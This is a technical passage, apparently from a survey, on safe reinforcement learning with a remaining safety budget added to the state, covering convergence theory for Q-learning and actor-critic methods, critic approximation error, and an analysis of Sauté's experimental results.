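Placing a bin edge at zero removes this problem but not the jumps in the value function. Suppose the agent makes one decision, and an action with a cost of 0.35 gives a reward of 10. With a large penalty, the value is 10 for budgets of at least 0.35 and 0 for smaller budgets. A bin from 0.3 to 0.4 has a single value, which must be wrong by at least 5 somewhere in the bin. Narrower bins reduce the number of budgets affected but not the largest error, as long as 0.35 lies inside a bin rather than on an edge. The policy also makes one choice for the whole bin, so it either exceeds a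 budget of 0.32 or gives up the reward at a budget of 0.38.

Replacing the jump in the reward with a slope would restore continuity. If the reward fell linearly from 1 at z = 0 to −100 at z = −0.1, the first result would apply, provided that the cost is continuous and the original transitions are weakly continuous. But small violations would incur only small penalties, and L_r would be at least 1,010, which would make the third bound even less useful.

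*How to discretize continuous state-action spaces in Q-learning* (2024) instead learns two tables, one below and one above the true values of the continuous problem. A persistent gap between them could show where a budget bin contains a jump.

If the original state space is finite, rounding the budget in the update itself is more reliable. The state and rounded budget then form a true MDP, so the standard Q-learning theorem applies. McMahan and Zhu's guarantee also avoids the continuity problem, because it measures error as a change in the budget rather than in value.

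Training every level from each transition makes a safe version of this rounding easy to implement. Biçer and colleagues point out that a planner can choose the weights within each bin, whereas in learning the exploration policy determines them. But an agent that computes updates for budgets other than its current one can choose which budgets to use. If it always uses the lowest budget in each bin and rounds the next budget down, it learns the values for an agent that loses a little budget at every step.

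A policy that never overspends in this rounded problem also never overspends when the agent tracks its exact budget. The exact budget is always at least the lowest value in its bin, so the same action leaves at least as much budget as in the rounded problem. Rounding does lose some reward. If the original state is also continuous, the difficulty returns, because nearby states in the same bin can have slightly different costs and fall on opposite sides of the limit.

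### Exploration with a budget that only falls

The conditions on exploration also restrict how the agent can gather data. In a task that never ends, an undiscounted budget falls until it stops changing or the agent has overspent. If exploration keeps incurring costs, the long-run distribution puts all its weight on overspent states. Every bin with a positive budget then has zero weight, so the averages r̄ and P̄ are undefined there, and the agent visits these bins only finitely often.

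Restarting episodes from a fixed distribution over states and budgets solves this if episodes have a finite average length. The long-run distribution then reflects how much of an average episode the agent spends at each state-budget pair. The guarantee covers only budgets that exploration reaches. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) describes a similar restriction for agents that act on beliefs about a hidden state. The usual recurrence condition often cannot be assumed there, so the initial state may not be arbitrary.

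Some later work makes a stronger assumption. *Reinforcement Learning for Jointly Optimal Coding and Control Policies* (2024) applies quantised Q-learning to control over a communication channel and assumes that, under every stationary policy, the process can move from any state to any other. Restarting episodes does not satisfy this assumption, because a policy that never spends any budget never reaches the lower budget levels.

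### Automata as the extra state variable

Some safety rules depend on the order of events instead of a running total. For example, a robot may have to visit one place and then another, and avoid a certain area until it has reached the first. An automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state when specified events occur, can track this progress. A simple automaton that counts down can also track a budget with whole-number costs.

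*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) translates rules written in temporal logic into an automaton, then adds the automaton's current state and the goals relevant at that stage to the robot's state. The automaton has finitely many states and a known update, so adding its state restores the Markov property without rounding. The safety condition can change when the automaton changes state.

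Their agent learns two tables. One holds ordinary reward values, and the other, Q_safe, estimates the lowest safety margin the agent will experience in the future. The margin g(x, a) is positive when the agent satisfies the current safety condition and negative when it violates it. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest reward value among those whose Q_safe is above a limit, normally zero. For the current policy π, the safety values satisfy

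Q_safe(x, a) = (1 − γ_c) g(x, a) + γ_c E[min(g(x, a), Q_safe(x′, π(x′)))]

where γ_c now discounts future safety margins. Since |min(g, u) − min(g, v)| ≤ |u − v|, the right-hand side is a γ_c-contraction for a fixed policy when γ_c < 1. At γ_c = 1 this property disappears. If the margin is always 1 and the agent stays in one state, the equation becomes Q_safe = min(1, Q_safe), which every number up to 1 satisfies.

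With γ_c below 1, however, the agent can miss distant dangers. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash j steps later, and −1 from then on. The solution is Q_safe = 1 − 2γ_c^j. With γ_c = 0.9, this is positive when the crash is seven or more steps away, so the agent classifies the state as safe even though the crash is unavoidable. With γ_c = 0.99, the threshold is 69 steps, and with γ_c = 0.999 it is 693. No fixed γ_c below 1 is enough to detect every danger, which is why the convergence proof must let γ_c approach 1.

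Manganaris and colleagues do this with three learning speeds. The safety table changes fastest, the reward table more slowly, and γ_c rises slowest. While γ_c is nearly constant, the contraction brings the safety table to its fixed point, and the reward table then settles. As γ_c rises, both tables follow their moving limits. The printed update for γ_c would make it converge to 1/2, but the differential equation in the proof corresponds to adding a small multiple of 1 − γ_c at each step, which makes it converge to 1.

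A more serious gap in the proof is that it treats the set of permitted actions as constant while the reward table converges. This set depends on Q_safe, which depends on the current policy and therefore on the reward table. When two actions have nearly equal reward values, a tiny change in those values can switch the policy and make Q_safe jump. The standard theorem for two learning speeds requires the limit of the fast table to change smoothly with the slow one. ProSh avoids the dependence on the reward table because its cost critic estimates the lowest achievable cost, whatever the reward.

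Random transitions cause two further problems. First, the constraint applies to the expected lowest margin, so a policy with a lowest margin of 1 on 90% of trajectories and −1 on the rest satisfies it with an expected value of 0.8. Second, the recursion can overestimate this expected value. Suppose the current margin is 0.5 and the lowest later margin is equally likely to be 1 or −1, but the agent still doesn't know which when it reaches the next state. That state has a safety value of 0, so at γ_c = 1 the recursion gives min(0.5, 0) = 0. The true expected minimum is the average of 0.5 and −1, which is −0.25. The claim that the final policy never violates the safety condition when violations are avoidable is therefore plausible only for deterministic environments.

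The experiments used neural networks, which the proof for finite tables does not cover. Manganaris and colleagues trained three simulated robots to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe region. Their method succeeded in 85% to 100% of test episodes, depending on the robot, compared with at most 15% for two earlier methods based on automata. They also replaced the lowest margin with a discounted sum of costs and chose the best of four limits on that sum. With this change, the average success rate fell from 75% to 5% across the tasks with safety rules, excluding one that repeats forever.

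## Actor-critic methods on the augmented state space

Q-learning needs a finite table, so the designer has to round a continuous budget or cut its range into bins. An actor-critic method can use the exact budget as an input to a policy π_θ(a | s, z) with parameters θ, and it can handle continuous actions. But most of its convergence theorems guarantee only convergence to a stationary point. It also learns by trying random actions, which may violate an almost-sure constraint.

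### The policy gradient with a budget

Let J(θ) be the policy's expected discounted sum of reshaped rewards. The policy gradient theorem states that

∇J(θ) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,z,a} d_θ(s, z) π_θ(a | s, z) Q_θ(s, z, a) ∇log π_θ(a | s, z)

Here Q_θ(s, z, a) is the value of taking action a at (s, z) and then following the policy. The discounted share of time that the agent spends at (s, z) is d_θ(s, z) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, z_t = z).

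The standard proof of the policy gradient theorem works without changes. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum in which only the action terms depend on θ, so the gradient contains no terms from the budget update or the rest of the environment's dynamics. The formula also doesn't differentiate the reward with respect to z, so it remains valid despite the jump at z = 0, which ruled out the error bounds for quantised Q-learning.

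With a finite penalty n, the contraction argument also applies to the critic, and the noise in the gradient estimates stays finite, although its variance can grow with n².

The formula weights states by d_θ, but an agent that simply follows its policy visits late states more often than d_θ implies. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) point out in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that the usual estimate is unbiased only for samples from d_θ. They knew of no rigorous convergence proof for discounted methods of this type that sample by following the policy. The mismatch affects budgets in particular, because low budgets tend to occur late. With γ = 0.99, step 500 has a weight of 0.0066 relative to the first step, so the policy's behavior there has almost no effect on the true gradient.

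### Ergodicity and a budget that only falls

Many convergence proofs assume ergodicity, meaning that the process settles into the same long-run distribution from every starting state. Georgoudios, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms*, assume it for every policy that gives all actions positive probability. They study problems with finitely many states and actions, and use neural networks with one hidden layer for the actor and the critic. As the width of the hidden layers and the training time tend to infinity, the critic approaches the true values and the actor approaches a stationary point.

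If the budget only falls and the process never restarts, all the long-run weight can end up on overspent states, as with quantised Q-learning. Georgoudios and colleagues define an auxiliary process that jumps back to the initial distribution with probability 1 − γ at each step. Its long-run distribution is d_θ, so it also corrects the sampling mismatch. If the initial distribution covers all budgets, every augmented state has positive weight. But their critic learns from the process without restarts, so it would need restarts too if the budget only falls. They also assume rewards between −1 and 1. Dividing the reshaped rewards by a penalty of n = 10,000 meets this condition but shrinks task rewards of at most 1 to at most 0.0001.

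As in Q-learning with resets, the critic must not count the value of the next episode. Suppose the second play of Left earns only 0.4 in the Left/Right example with a budget of 2. With γ = 0.9, playing Left twice is best within one episode, since 1 + 0.9 · 0.4 = 1.36 exceeds the 1 earned by playing it once. If the critic treats the restart as an ordinary transition, however, ending the episode early brings a fresh budget sooner. Playing Left once per episode is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26, while playing it twice is worth 1.36/(1 − 0.9³) = 5.02, so the agent learns to leave half its budget unused. The critic should assign a value of zero to a true end. After an artificial restart, it should use the value of the state that would otherwise have come next.

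For episodes with a fixed time limit, Chow and colleagues also add a time counter to the state. Without the counter, the same (s, z) can occur one step or hundreds of steps from the end of an episode.

### A global optimum for finite problems

Singh and colleagues prove more than convergence to a stationary point. In their algorithm, the critic keeps a table of values V(x), where x here stands for the augmented state (s, z). The actor keeps a number ϑ(x, a) between −M and M for each action and chooses a with probability proportional to e^ϑ(x, a). After each step, the agent computes

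δ = r_n(x, a) + γV(x′) − V(x)

It then adds α_k δ to V(x) and β_k δ to ϑ(x, a), and clips ϑ(x, a) to the allowed range.

Once the critic has settled, the average change in ϑ(x, a) is proportional to how often the agent takes a in x, times how much better a is than the policy's average there. This is the policy gradient for such a table, except that long-run visit frequencies replace d_θ. In a table, the agent can improve its behaviour in one state without worsening it in another, so these frequencies affect only the speed of learning, provided they are all positive. ϑ(x, a) rises to M for the best actions and falls to −M for worse ones. The limit is therefore the best policy that the range allows, and the proof covers an agent that simply follows its policy.

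With α_k proportional to (log k)/k and β_k proportional to 1/k, the critic's error shrinks like (log k)/√k, which is slower than the loss in value shrinks. The table below shows whether the assumptions hold when the state is augmented with a remaining budget.

| Assumption | With a remaining budget |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | Holds for whole-number costs with γ_c = 1, if all negative budgets share one state |
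| Bounded rewards | Holds for a finite n |
| Transition probabilities that vary smoothly with the actor's parameters | Holds, because the budget update does not depend on them |
| A unique long-run distribution and a bounded average time to reach some reference state, for every allowed policy | Can hold even without restarts, with an overspent reference state |
| A path from every state to every other | Fails without restarts, because no path leads to a higher budget |

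In the Left/Right example, restarts create the missing path, because the agent can go from 2 to 1 to 0 to overspent, then return to 2 by playing Right. But the theorem is stated for a process without episodes. Giving the end of an episode a value of zero preserves the critic's contraction, but the actor's part of the proof would need to be rechecked.

Limiting the actor's numbers to M also reduces the achievable reward. If rewards are at most R in absolute value, the total loss over all states is at most 2|X|(|A| − 1)R e^(−2M)/(1 − γ)², where |X| and |A| are the numbers of augmented states and actions. For the Left/Right example with γ = 0.9 and n = 2, this bound is 1,600e^(−2M), which falls below 0.1 at about M = 4.84. At that value, the best allowed policy still plays Left at budget 0 about once in 16,000 visits. Raising M makes this rarer, but the agent also tries the worse actions less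 often, which slows learning by a factor that the convergence rate does not show.

### Entropy regularisation and linear critics

In *Convergence of an Actor-Critic Gradient Flow for Entropy Regularised MDPs*, Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2025) prove a global convergence result for continuous states and actions. At each step, the agent receives a penalty of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and a fixed reference distribution over actions. This keeps the policy random by discouraging it from moving far from the reference distribution. The critic is a linear function of fixed features, and the actor multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's estimated advantage.

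In the continuous-time limit of these updates, if the critic learns faster than the actor by a ratio that grows exponentially, the best policy found up to time t approaches the regularised optimum at the rate e^(−τt/2). This guarantee applies to the best policy so far, which may not be the latest one.

Three assumptions matter for a budget:

- The cost, here the negative of the reshaped reward, must be bounded, which again requires a finite n.
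- The features must be linearly independent under a fixed distribution over states and actions. This replaces ergodicity, and the designer can choose a distribution that covers every budget. The proof uses data from runs that start from this distribution, with later steps discounted, so at least a share 1 − γ of the data always follows it.
- The value function Q of every policy must be an exact linear function of the features.

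The second assumption determines how fast the critic must be relative to the actor. At the start, the ratio of their speeds must exceed 1/(ω(1 − γ)(1 − √γ)), where ω measures how well the fixed distribution covers the features. For a table with equal weight on every entry, ω is one divided by the number of entries. With γ = 0.9, the single state of the Left/Right example has two entries, so the ratio must exceed about 390. Augmenting the state with four budget levels gives eight entries and raises this minimum to about 1,560.

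The third assumption is the hardest to meet. It holds when Q is stored in a table. It also holds if the original problem has whole-number costs and linear transitions and rewards, because one can copy each feature for every combination of cost and budget level. It generally fails with continuous costs. If a policy's next action costs about 0.3, Q drops sharply where the current action leaves a budget of about 0.3. For another policy, the drop may be at 0.4. Since the drop can occur anywhere, no finite set of features can represent every policy's values.

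Zorba and colleagues also assume exact integrals instead of samples, so their theorem does not yet cover an algorithm that an agent could run.

The regularised optimal policy also carries some risk. In the Left/Right example with n = 2, τ = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, it plays Left about once in every 5,600 visits to budget 0.

### Why random policies conflict with almost-sure safety

Suppose the agent can reach an augmented state in which some action is infeasible. A softmax policy, such as Singh and colleagues' actor, takes that action with positive probability, after which no later choice can guarantee staying within the safety budget. A Gaussian policy has the same problem if the infeasible actions fill an interval. Under an infinite penalty, these policies all have a value of minus infinity whatever their parameters, so there is no gradient to follow.

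Small risks of taking an unsafe action add up over an episode, and a large budget only delays them. If the unsafe actions begin three standard deviations from a Gaussian policy's mean, the agent has a 0.135% chance of taking one at a given step. If it faces the same risk at each of 1,000 steps, it has a 74% chance of taking at least one.

If the designer reduces the standard deviation σ to zero during training, the gradient estimates become noisier without bound and the smoothness conditions in the proofs fail in the limit, because the term ∇log π_θ for the mean has a standard deviation of 1/σ.

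### Masks, limited ranges and switching off the noise

Action masking sets the probability of every infeasible action to zero and rescales the others. If the designer knows the minimal budgets of Castellano and colleagues in advance, the mask depends only on (s, z). The policy gradient formula then applies to the remaining actions, and the policy can explore all of them without risk of exceeding the budget.

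A mask that changes during learning abruptly alters the transition probabilities. Convergence can still be proved in a finite problem, because each newly observed outcome can only raise the estimated minimal budgets. The mask therefore changes finitely many times, and a convergence theorem can apply from the last change onward. The agent may still exceed its budget before that change.

For continuous actions, the designer can replace an infeasible proposed action with the nearest feasible one. This correction counts as part of the environment, so the gradient formula remains valid if log π_θ is evaluated at the proposed action. Evaluating the Gaussian log-density at the corrected action instead would bias the gradient.

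The policy's range of actions must shrink with the remaining budget z. A distribution with a fixed range, such as a Gaussian squashed into the interval from −1 to 1, is not enough, because it still covers every action in that range, including those that exceed the budget. In a one-step problem where action a uses an amount a of the budget, the policy could choose a fraction u between 0 and 1 and take the action a = zu, which never exceeds the budget. The range may depend on z but not on the policy parameters θ, because the policy gradient formula leaves out the effect of moving the range's limits. For example, if the policy chooses a uniformly between 0 and θ and the reward is a, the expected reward is θ/2, which has a slope of 1/2, but the formula gives −1/2.

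Another option is to explore with noise during training and then use only the mean action. Li and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Actor–Critic Learning for Risk-Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulation*, do this for a linear system with quadratic costs and a limit on the variability of the state. They update the critic, actor and multiplier at different speeds and prove almost-sure convergence. Removing the Gaussian noise after training does no harm in this setting, because the noise does not change which linear rule is best.

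With a budget, the noise can change the best mean. Suppose the agent makes one decision, drawing a from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. It earns a if a is at most 1/2, and otherwise receives a penalty of 10. The best mean is about 0.23, which leaves a margin for the noise. If the agent then takes the mean action without noise, it is safe but earns less than half of the possible 0.5.

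In other problems, the mean action is less safe than the noisy policy. Suppose the reward for action a is −a², the policy's standard deviation is 1, and any action between −0.1 and 0.1 incurs a penalty of 20. The best mean is 0, where the noisy policy lands in the unsafe band about 8% of the time and the mean action always does. The convergence theorem covers the noisy policy, so the designer has to check the mean action separately.

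### Four learning speeds for a CVaR constraint

Chow and colleagues' method, whose journal version appeared in 2017, maximises expected return subject to a limit B on CVaR. Using the threshold formula for CVaR, they look for a saddle point of

L(θ, ν, λ) = expected return − λ [ν + (1/α) E max(C − ν, 0) − B]

The state again includes the distance x to the threshold. At the end of an episode, the agent receives a penalty of (λ/α) max(−x, 0). For fixed ν and λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with state (s, x).

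Their actor-critic algorithm changes four quantities, listed from fastest to slowest:

1. After each step, the critic updates a linear estimate of the value of (s, x).
2. The threshold ν moves towards the cost that a fraction α of episodes exceed. In one version, an episode that reaches or exceeds the threshold raises ν by a step proportional to 1/α − 1, and any other episode lowers it by a step proportional to 1. With α = 0.05, the upward steps are 19 times as large, so ν settles where 5% of episodes exceed it.
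3. The policy parameters θ follow the policy gradient, based on the critic's estimates.
4. The multiplier λ rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds B and falls otherwise.

The ratio of each step size to the next larger one tends to zero, so the two-timescale argument applies at each level.

The theorem states that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. It assumes finitely many original states and actions, a fixed upper limit on episode length, a policy that satisfies the constraint with strict inequality, and samples from d_θ. The critic's Bellman error must also tend to zero. A linear critic with fewer features than augmented states usually retains some error, so it meets this condition only if its features are unusually well chosen.

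Chow and colleagues note that x takes only finitely many values because episodes are bounded. This is true for a fixed threshold ν, but ν changes during training and shifts all the values of x, so the features must be defined on a continuous range.

The speed argument also requires the policy's limit to vary smoothly with λ, which can fail when the optimal policy is random. In the earlier example, one action earned 1 and cost 10 with probability 0.1, and the best policy took it half the time. The policy moves towards always taking this action when λ is below 0.1 and towards never taking it when λ is above 0.1. As with long-run averages, the policy may therefore keep switching even if λ settles.

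Wang and colleagues criticise this type of guarantee for being only local and asymptotic. Their policy-gradient method, which optimises a risk measure instead of limiting it, has a global guarantee under the conditions described earlier. They also prove that its updates steadily improve a lower bound on the risk measure.

Chow and colleagues give a simpler variant that estimates gradients from complete trajectories. It uses no critic, so it does not require the condition on the Bellman error, but its gradient estimates are noisier.

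Their version for chance constraints is closer to Sauté. The extra variable starts at the budget, and the agent receives a single penalty of λ if none of the budget is left at the end. In effect, λ is a penalty n that the algorithm adjusts until the probability of using up the budget is at most δ. This version is undiscounted, so the agent can sample by following its policy.

### PPO, TRPO and SAC

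Sootla and colleagues ran Sauté with three widely used deep-learning algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). None of the theorems in this section covers these algorithms as usually implemented. The algorithms' critics are neural networks with several layers, trained with step sizes that do not shrink as the theorems require. The actor and the critic often learn at similar speeds, so the critic may not have converged when the actor uses it. PPO and TRPO also typically sample by following the policy and omit the weights γ^t.

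PPO uses each batch of data for several updates and ignores a sample once the probability of its action has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, so the combined update is no longer a step along ∇J. This clipping also limits the effect of a large penalty. If each batch can lower the probability of an unsafe action by about 20%, reducing it from 10% to 0.01% takes about 31 batches that contain the action, however large n is, and fewer batches contain the action as it becomes rarer.

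TRPO limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive policies to a constant, so its updates need not shrink over time and the policy may never converge. Zorba and colleagues use a similar actor that replaces this hard limit with a penalty, but their theorem requires exact integrals and a critic that learns much faster than the actor.

SAC learns from stored transitions generated by earlier policies, so its data do not follow d_θ for the current policy. It also computes the actor's gradient by differentiating the critic with respect to the action, so the jump at the budget limit matters again. In the one-step problem with a limit of 1/2, a penalty of 10, a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the true gradient with respect to the mean is about −24.6, because a higher mean makes overspending more likely. The exact reward has a slope of 1 below the limit and 0 above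 it, so SAC's formula would give 0.84, which has the wrong sign. A neural network replaces the jump with a steep slope, and the accuracy of the gradient depends on the accuracy of that slope.

Many versions of SAC also adjust τ to keep the policy's average randomness at a chosen level. A larger penalty may then lead to a larger τ instead of a safer policy, unless the policy can be more random in states where mistakes are not penalized.

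## Approximation error with neural networks

Deep-learning versions of Sauté store the critic in a neural network instead of a table. When training changes the network's value at one budget, its values at other budgets change too. The Bellman operator is still a contraction, but the algorithm can apply it only approximately, and the approximate update may not be a contraction.

### A contraction followed by a projection

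Fitted value iteration shows the problem in its simplest form. In each sweep, the algorithm computes the targets TV_k at the augmented states in its data. It then picks the function that best fits these targets, usually by least squares, weighting each state by its share of the data. This fitting step is called a projection and written Π, so the update is V_{k+1} = ΠTV_k.

The operator T shrinks the largest gap between two functions by a factor of γ. If the critic is a linear function of fixed features, Π never increases the weighted squared distance between two functions, but it can increase their largest gap. Because these guarantees apply to different distances, they do not ensure that ΠT is a contraction, and ΠT can increase both distances.

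John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a two-state counterexample in 1996, which also works as a story about a budget. In the first state the agent has some budget left. One step later it has none, and it stays in that second state forever. All rewards are zero, so the true value of both states is 0. The critic has one parameter w and assigns the value w to the first state and 2w to the second. The target for both states is then 2γw_k, and with equal weights the least-squares fit is

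w_{k+1} = (6/5) γ w_k

For γ = 0.99, each sweep multiplies the error by 1.188, and 20 sweeps multiply it by about 31. The critic can represent the true values exactly with w = 0, but the iteration moves away from them.

The algorithm diverges because it bootstraps, meaning that its targets contain its own estimate 2w_k, and because its data are off-policy. Half of the data come from the first state, although the process leaves that state after one step. If all the data came from the second state, where the process stays in the long run, the update would be w_{k+1} = γw_k, which converges.

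This is an instance of a general result for linear critics that evaluate a fixed policy. If the weights match the policy's long-run distribution, the evaluation operator is a γ-contraction in the same weighted distance that Π does not increase. When the budget can only fall, this distribution may cover only the final budgets, but the discounted distribution d_θ from the policy gradient also works. A state's weight under d_θ is at least γ times its weight one step later, so averaging over next states multiplies the weighted squared distance by at most 1/γ. Discounting multiplies the squared distance by γ², so each sweep multiplies the distance by at most √γ. The same √γ appears in Zorba and colleagues' condition on the critic's speed. In the two-state example, d_θ gives the states weights of 0.01 and 0.99, and each sweep multiplies the error by about 0.992.

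Q-learning lacks this protection because the maximum over actions evaluates a different policy from the one that gathered the data. SAC is also off-policy, since it learns from transitions that earlier policies generated. Relabelling transitions with random budgets is harmless in a table, but with function approximation it also weights the budgets in a way that no policy would. Dividing the budget into bins avoids the problem because the projection then only averages values within each bin, and averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two value functions.

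### When convergence is restored

Georgoudios and colleagues restore convergence for finite problems by using infinitely wide networks, whose critic can match every true value, so the projection no longer distorts anything. They divide the output of a network with N hidden units by N^β, where β lies between 1/2 and 1, and calculate how far a network of finite width is from the limit. The main systematic error shrinks like N^(β−1) or N^(1/2−β), whichever is slower. It shrinks fastest at β = 3/4, where the rate is N^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many units. Their experiments nevertheless favoured β near 1, where random variation between training runs is smallest. Part of the systematic error seems to disappear quickly during training.

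*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) addresses problems in which any violation is unacceptable, and has a similar gap between theory and practice. With a budget of zero, the remaining budget stays at zero until the first violation, so a safe policy needs only the original state. Each update finds the largest reduction in expected cost among policies close to the current one, then maximises reward among those that achieve a fixed fraction of that reduction. In a finite problem with exact updates and a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, the cost converges to its minimum and the reward to the best possible at that cost. For neural networks, Wagner and colleagues prove only that a small enough step lowers the expected cost if the cost gradient is not zero, and does not lower the reward if the cost and reward gradients are compatible.

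Neither result covers the networks in the Sauté experiments, where the critics for PPO and TRPO had two hidden layers of 64 units and took a continuous budget as input.

### How critic errors scale with the penalty

Even a critic that has converged will have some error. Suppose that |Q(x, a) − Q∗(x, a)| ≤ ε for every augmented state x = (s, z) and every action. The critic may overrate the action it prefers by ε and underrate the best action by ε, so the greedy choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The agent can lose this amount again at every later step, and its total loss is at most

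2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ)

If task rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and n = 200, the task return is at most 100, while an agent that exceeds its safety budget at the start receives −200 at every later step, or about −20,000 in total. An error of 1% of this penalty range is 200, twice the largest difference between two task returns. A critic with errors of this size could rank the safe policies in any order.

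The bound is then 2 · 200/0.01 = 40,000, which exceeds the range of values and so guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1, which is 1% of the best possible task return, requires an error of at most 0.005, about one four-millionth of the range.

If the critic's error is a fixed share of the range, the bound grows in proportion to n. In an earlier example, a penalty of 1,370 kept overspending below 1%. That penalty gives a range of about 137,000, so a 1% error is 1,370. Dividing all rewards by n leaves these proportions unchanged. Short episodes help little, because over 200 steps the penalties still add up to about 17,300, while the task return is at most 87.

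The bound describes the worst case. An equal error for every action leaves the greedy choice unchanged, and errors at overspent states do little direct harm because no action there can restore the budget. But training a network on squared error prioritizes reducing the errors at these states. A 1% error at a value of −20,000 adds 40,000 to the loss, while mistaking a perfect safe policy for a worthless one adds at most 10,000.

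In an infinite-horizon problem, every overspent state has the known value −n/(1 − γ), so the designer can supply this value instead of having the network learn it. But the targets for actions that exceed the budget still include this value, so the network must fit a steep drop.

### Blurring the jump at zero

The true value function jumps at z = 0, dropping from at least 0 to −20,000 in the example. The usual networks are continuous in their inputs, so they must spread this drop over some interval, and the resulting error depends on where the interval lies.

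Suppose the agent scales its remaining budget z to start at 1, a safe policy has a value of 50 near the limit, and the critic's estimate falls linearly from 50 at z = 0.01 to −20,000 at z = −0.01. At z = 0.005, the critic's estimate is about −5,000 instead of 50. The agent therefore avoids using the last 1% of its budget, which keeps it safe but forgoes any reward it could have earned by using that budget.

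If the drop instead runs from z = 0 to z = −0.02, the agent can use its whole budget, but the critic estimates a penalty of only about 100, instead of 20,000, for exceeding it by 0.0001. A larger penalty makes the slope steeper and narrows the range of overspending that looks worthwhile. But when the slope extends above zero, a larger penalty also lowers the critic's value estimates for budgets that are still safe.

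Bootstrapping carries both kinds of error to higher budgets. The maximum over actions favours those with overestimated values, so the agent is particularly likely to choose an action that slightly exceeds the budget but looks safe. Further jumps occur at each budget where a rewarding action first becomes feasible.

Whole-number costs make approximation easier. If each unit of cost uses 1/25 of the budget, the remaining budget can never be between 0 and −0.04, so the critic's estimate can drop anywhere in that gap without causing an error at a budget the agent can reach. The pendulum tasks in the Sauté experiments have continuous costs, so they have no such gap.

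### The Sauté experiments

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated each trained policy on 100 trajectories, or 25 for one slow planning method. They plotted individual outliers because averages are of little use for checking an almost-sure constraint.

In the first task, the agent swings up a pendulum while keeping its exposure to a range of unsafe angles within a budget of 30. No evaluated trajectory exceeded the budget when the agent used Sauté with PPO, TRPO or SAC. Some trajectories exceeded it under the Lagrangian versions of these algorithms and under constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost at each update. Two model-based methods also stayed within the budget with Sauté, but lost some reward.

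On a double pendulum with a cost budget of 40, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the budget on average by incurring high costs from some starting positions and low costs from others. Sauté TRPO had the best overall results. In Reacher, where the budget was 10, the 99% quantile of costs during training was 9.1 with Sauté and 10.9 to 17.4 with the other constrained methods. Sauté's task reward was within 1% of unconstrained TRPO's.

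Violations remained in the two Safety Gym tasks, in which a robot must reach a goal next to an unsafe area. The evaluation plots show a few trajectories over the budget, and in a few others the agent sacrificed task performance to avoid risk. In the training records for the car robot, Sauté's cost had a mean of 0.22 and a 99% quantile of 0. At most 1% of episodes therefore had any cost, and those episodes must have averaged at least 22. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, about 20 here, so at least one training episode also exceeded it. Lagrangian TRPO had a mean cost of 16.7 and a 99% quantile of 64.

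When the budget was removed from the network's input, the policy for the double pendulum received much less reward and left much of its budget unused, as one would expect of an agent that cannot tell how much it has left. The effect was small on the single pendulum. Episodes there began near the same position, so the budget changed over time in a similar way in every episode, and the pendulum's state was probably a good indication of how much budget remained.

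The budget input also lets one policy work for several budgets. Policies trained only with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from some outliers. At 80, the agent starts with a larger budget than the network was trained on. Drawing the initial budget at random from 5 to 100 during training gave safer results.

Sootla and colleagues also varied the penalty on the double pendulum, again with a budget of 40:

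| Penalty n | Mean task reward | Mean cost | 95% quantile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

At least 95% of trajectories stayed within the budget even with n = 0, which adds no explicit penalty for overspending. Task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and stop once the agent overspends, so losing them is already a penalty. Raising n to 100 reduced the number of cost outliers. Sootla and colleagues attribute the extra outliers at n = 10,000 and above to numerical problems.

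The reward declined far less at large n than the worst-case bound allows. One likely reason is that TRPO limits the size of each policy change, so multiplying all values by a constant does not change the update. The mean cost was about 95% of the budget at every n, so any excess caution near z = 0 affected only a small part of the budget.

### What 500 safe trajectories establish

A finite test cannot establish that the pendulum policies are safe with probability one, which is how Sootla and colleagues describe them. If a policy violates the constraint on a trajectory with probability p, the chance of no violations in 500 independent trajectories is (1 − p)^500, which is at least 5% for every p up to about 0.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore shows that the violation rate is below about 0.6%, or one trajectory in 170. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about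 30,000 trajectories without a violation.

The 500 trajectories also come from only five trained policies, so the 0.6% limit applies to the average violation rate of those five. For a single policy with 100 safe trajectories, the limit is about 3%. The test is even weaker evidence about the training method. Even if 45% of training runs produced unsafe policies, five runs would all produce safe ones with probability 0.55^5, or about 5%.

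### Independent re-runs

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), who developed OmniSafe at Peking University, ran Sauté on a larger set of tasks. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* benchmark reports results for a cost limit of 25 after ten million training steps.

In six tasks where a simulated robot must limit its speed, Sauté had a mean cost below 19 with both PPO and TRPO. The eight navigation tasks were harder, and five of the 16 combinations of task and algorithm had a mean cost above 25, with a maximum of 74.6.

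At least six of the other 11 results must also include violations, because their standard deviations are too large for their means. If every cost lies between 0 and 25 and the mean is m, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(25 − m)). For Sauté TRPO in CarGoal1, where a car drives to a series of goals past hazards, the mean was 23.6, so the standard deviation could be at most 5.8 without a violation, but the reported value was 26.4.

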